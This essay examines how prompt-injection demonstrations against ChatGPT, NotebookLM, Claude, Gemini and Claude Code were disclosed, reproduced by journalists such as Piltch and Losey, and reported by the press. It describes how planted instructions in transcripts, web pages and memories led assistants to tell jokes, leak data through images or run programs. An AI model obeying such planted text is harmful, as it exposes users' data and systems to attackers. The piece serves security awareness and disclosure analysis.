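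Withholding the text of the attack reduces this risk. Rehberger withheld it for ChatGPT in August 2025 and for Claude that October, when he wrote that he wanted "to protect the innocent". But his NotebookLM post included the malicious text and the working document while the flaw was still open. Schwartzman went further and released his code, arguing that the leak affected every user of the current ChatGPT models and that OpenAI could easily stop it by temporarily blocking access to user-supplied addresses. Full details let other researchers check a claim, but a video without the text warns the public almost as well, so the extra risk is hard to justify when the main purpose is to warn.

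The case for telling users about a vulnerability is strongest when they can act on the information. Claude's default setting allowed connections only to the approved addresses, so a user could reasonably have assumed it was safe. After reading Rehberger's post, that user could turn network access off or shorten the list. NotebookLM's users could keep confidential files away from documents sent by strangers. Other advice is much harder to follow. Anthropic told Claude Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection, and PromptArmor published its attack partly to show users what such actions look like. A recording is a good way to teach this, but only when the attack produces visible signs, which the hidden leak in the ChatGPT memory attack did not.

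## How journalists and other non-specialists used the videos

In May 2023, Rehberger used instructions planted in a YouTube transcript to make ChatGPT tell a joke as a genie. This demonstration was among the easiest for outsiders to check. The video was a 30-second trailer for one of his talks, and he doesn't mention the instructions in it. They also told ChatGPT to print a line announcing that the attack had succeeded. When he asked ChatGPT for a summary of the video, it read the transcript through a plugin called VoxScript. Willison (2023) linked to Rehberger's post on May 15 and called it the first prompt injection against a ChatGPT plugin he had seen "in the wild".

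### Checking the joke

Avram Piltch, editor-in-chief of Tom's Hardware, tried the attack himself for his article *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*. He had ChatGPT summarize Rehberger's trailer several times, and it added a joke in about 20 percent of the attempts. It usually left out the genie and never printed the line saying the attack had succeeded.

Piltch then edited the transcripts of his own site's videos. ChatGPT added a corny joke to its summary of a graphics card unboxing video and ended its summary of an old laptop video with lyrics from the Rick Astley song used in the Rickrolling prank. Most of his other experiments failed. ChatGPT ignored instructions to use emojis or tell a particular kind of joke, and he could not get the attack to work through another YouTube plugin or two plugins that read PDFs. He still thought a 20 percent success rate was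 bad.

Ralph Losey, a lawyer who writes about law and technology, tested the reported attack on May 18 and again early the next morning because it "sounded like a bogus claim" (*Testing a Red Team’s Claim of a Successful “Injection Attack” of ChatGPT-4*, 2023). The genie introduced itself and told the same joke every time. As in Piltch's tests, the line announcing success never appeared.

Neither gave an exact number of attempts, so chance may explain some of the difference between "every time" and 20 percent. The plugin or the model may also have changed between the tests. But their reports still give readers some idea of which parts of the attack worked reliably.

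Losey found Rehberger's recording of the attack only after repeating it himself. By then he was already convinced, because the trailer contained the attack and anyone with the plugin could ask ChatGPT to summarize it. But he used Rehberger's other videos to teach his readers, recommending a fifteen-minute introduction to prompt injection and reproducing a still from it.

Losey thought someone had patched the flaw soon after his tests. In the version of his article republished by EDRM, an organization for specialists in electronic evidence, he noted that the trailer had disappeared from YouTube on May 19. He wrote on his own site that YouTube had removed it briefly. If later attempts failed, the cause could have been either the missing trailer or a patch.

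A joke suits this kind of checking because the tester sees it in the chat window, needs no server to receive stolen data, and does no damage if the attack works. The result is also hard to attribute to chance, especially when a summary ends with the lyrics of the song the tester requested. A lawyer would have had more trouble testing the image-rendering leak, because the evidence for it is in a server log.

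The disadvantage of a joke is that it makes the problem look trivial. Piltch anticipated this and referred readers to Willison's list of worse possibilities, including stolen data and unwanted emails. A week later, after regular readers had seen the basic trick as a joke, Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* covered Rehberger's next demonstration, in which text on a web page made ChatGPT use other plugins that the user had not asked for.

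### The memory attack in the press

Journalists could not check the September 2024 memory attack as easily, because OpenAI had closed the leak by the time Rehberger published it. They relied on his post, his recording and one another's reporting.

Futurism credited the technology site Ars Technica with the story but also showed readers the recording. Al-Sibai, in *You Can Insert False Memories Into ChatGPT, Researcher Finds*, quoted Rehberger's statement in the narration that the attack is "memory-persistent now", and TechSpot quoted the same passage. Candid.Technology, a smaller site, embedded the recording in *Prompt injection exploit in ChatGPT macOS app leads to data theft* and described the invisible image that carried the data out.

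Other coverage drew on text. The Hacker News quoted the blog post, and SC Media's *Prolonged spyware injection possible with ChatGPT macOS flaw* relied on The Hacker News. TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* summarized the post without mentioning the video. *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*, on Schneier's security blog (2024), has two paragraphs on the attack and no video.

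Only some of the reports included all three facts readers needed to judge their own risk: OpenAI had stopped the leak, attackers could still plant memories, and ChatGPT's web version already had a safeguard against the leak.

| Report | Use of the recording | Leak fixed | Memories still at risk | Web version protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Sibai | Shown and quoted | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
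| TechSpot | Quoted and described | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candid.Technology | Shown and described | Yes | Yes | Implied |
| The Hacker News | None | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| TechRadar | None | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with the wrong history |
| Schneier | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

All three reports that used the recording warned that memories were still at risk, as did one of the three that didn't use it. The recording is unlikely to be the reason for the difference. It shows the leak working, so Rehberger must have made it with a version of the app that lacked the fix, and it can't show what risks remained after the fix. That information was in his written post, though Candid.Technology credited it to the video. Journalists who took the time to watch the recording may also have read the post more carefully.

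Even the better reports had mistakes. TechSpot said it was unclear whether the flaw existed in other versions of the app, although Embrace the Red had named the iPhone and Android apps as vulnerable. TechRadar presented the web version's safeguard as a response to the memory attack, but OpenAI had introduced it nine months earlier in response to the original image leak.

Schneier wrote that the victim had to open a link that "hosted a malicious image". In Rehberger's demonstration, the web page contained instructions, and the image was used to send the data out. One commenter concluded that OpenAI should start by fixing ChatGPT's "susceptibility to malicious images". That commenter and another also thought an attacker could poison a memory shared by all ChatGPT users, although Schneier had described the feature as using one person's past conversations. Rehberger's video might have prevented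 this misunderstanding, because it shows a single user's app opening a page and saving a memory.

### Whether the recordings exaggerated the risk

TechRadar added in its headline that the attack "might not be as bad as it sounds". It cited the safeguard on the web version, OpenAI's fix for the leak, and the option to turn memory off. The reassurance was fair about the leak Rehberger filmed, which no longer worked in the updated app, but less fair about planted memories, which TechRadar acknowledged were still possible.

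The coverage gives mixed evidence on whether vivid recordings make a threat seem worse than it is. Candid.Technology, which used the recording, was more alarmist than TechRadar, which did not. Candid.Technology wrote that the flaw "has allowed attackers to inject spyware", as though criminals had already exploited the flaw, whereas Rehberger had reported only his own demonstration. But TechSpot also used the recording and still included the reassuring facts about the fix and the web version.

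Headlines could also be alarming without a video. Inside Telecom's *ChatGPT's AI Memory Spyware Threatening macOS Again* opens by calling the flaw "newly patched", which contradicts its title. A professional body for accountants alerted its members with *Hacker adds False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data Indefinitely* (Chee and Harris, 2024), whose title suggested a continuing theft two months after OpenAI had stopped the leak. Rehberger's use of the word "spyware" probably influenced the tone of the coverage as much as his video did.

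These comparisons concern what journalists wrote, and readers may have reacted differently. A better test would be to show the recording to one group and a written account to another, then ask both how likely they thought such an attack was. A news report can also put a dramatic video next to an estimate of the risk. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*, from August 2025, included a video of another team's demonstration that showed the effects of the attack in a home. Engadget wrote below the headline that such attacks were "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against.

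### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

The smart-home attack also gave one of Rehberger's techniques a wider audience. WIRED's report, copied in the AI Incident Database, said that the attack waited for the user to say "thanks" before opening the windows. Rehberger had demonstrated this kind of delayed action against Gemini in February 2024 and February 2025. WIRED quoted him praising the other team for showing the danger "at large scale, with a lot of impact". In his 2025 demonstration, he had planted false information in Gemini's long-term memory, which is harder for the public to grasp than a window opening by itself. Ars Technica covered that demonstration, according to a Wikipedia article that PrivacyTools mirrors.

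Coverage of Rehberger's own work in these years seems to have stayed mostly in the technology and security press. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch September 2025* (2025), a digest for software developers, included the Month of AI Bugs, which Willison called a "fantastic and horrifying demonstration" of how widespread the flaws were. That December, the German technology site heise online covered Rehberger's congress talk in *39C3*, with an image from the presentation. The site reported that vendors had fixed many of the flaws but that the underlying problem remained.

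In September 2025, The Economist published an article for a more general audience on why AI systems might never be secure. Willison (2025) recounted that its journalist had interviewed him. One of the article's examples was a delivery company's chatbot that customers had got to swear at them, which the magazine called "annoying rather than costly".

Technology sites again provided most of the coverage of Rehberger's August 2026 attack on Claude Code. The Register covered it first. The Next Web's *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026) followed, mentioning the video and describing its harmless ending, in which the calculator opens on the victim's computer. Security researchers often open the calculator to prove that they can run a program of their choice. It serves the same purpose as the genie's joke, but a layperson may need to be told that the attacker could have run a harmful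 program instead. The Next Web also reported that the success rates were based on few runs, and included Rehberger's caution that the results were "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

No dated view counts appear to exist for Rehberger's recordings, so it is not known how many people watched them or how many of those viewers were outside the field. The same Next Web article did give an audience figure, but it was for an Anthropic post about Claude Code usage limits, which had 6.7 million views.

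### Demonstrations without a disaster

Rehberger's December 2025 essay about companies that mistake a lack of attacks for good security suggests why organizations might see these demonstrations and carry on as before. He borrows the phrase "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to explain the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA had found damaged rocket seals after earlier flights, but because those shuttles had come home safely, managers gradually came to accept the damage.

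Rehberger argued that companies are doing something similar with AI. They increasingly let a language model's output trigger important actions, even though the output is unpredictable and an attacker may have influenced it. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they stop having a person check the output because "it worked last time".

Willison (2025) linked the essay to his own worry. Without a headline-grabbing case of prompt injection causing "real economic harm", he asked, "is anyone going to care?"

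The lack of costly incidents is some evidence that criminals could not easily profit from these attacks. Researchers had been publishing working attacks for more than two years by then, and more victims should have come forward if profiting were easy. But the evidence is limited, because victims of the hidden image leak would not have known to report it. Companies have also given AI systems much more power since 2023, so a good record with chatbots that summarized videos is weak evidence that agents that run commands are safe.

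Demonstrations can correct viewers' belief that an attack is impossible. They are less effective against the belief that it will not happen to them, because the only victim shown is the researcher who set up the attack. Repetition may even make demonstrations easier to ignore. Even Willison, a sympathetic reader, introduced one of Rehberger's 2024 findings as "yet another example of the same vulnerability we see time and time again". NASA's engineers also had repeated warnings in the damaged seals, and the organization got used to them.

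Anthropic accepted Rehberger's Claude Code demonstration but did not change course. It told him that the automatic mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the mode was a convenience feature with a "best-effort" filter and "not a security guarantee". Yet Anthropic had made that mode the default two weeks earlier, and Willison thought the company was putting a great deal of faith in it. Anthropic evidently understood that the filter could fail. Many customers who kept the default setting probably did not, so the recording was more informative for them. The recording could also reveal problems that a count of incidents would miss. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but the automatic mode blocked the attempt.

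An organization that doubts whether prompt injection matters to it could test this as Piltch did in 2023, when he put the instructions into his own site's videos and watched how ChatGPT responded. It could run a harmless attack against its own assistant, with its own documents and settings, and count how often the attack works. Its managers would find it harder to dismiss the result as somebody else's problem.
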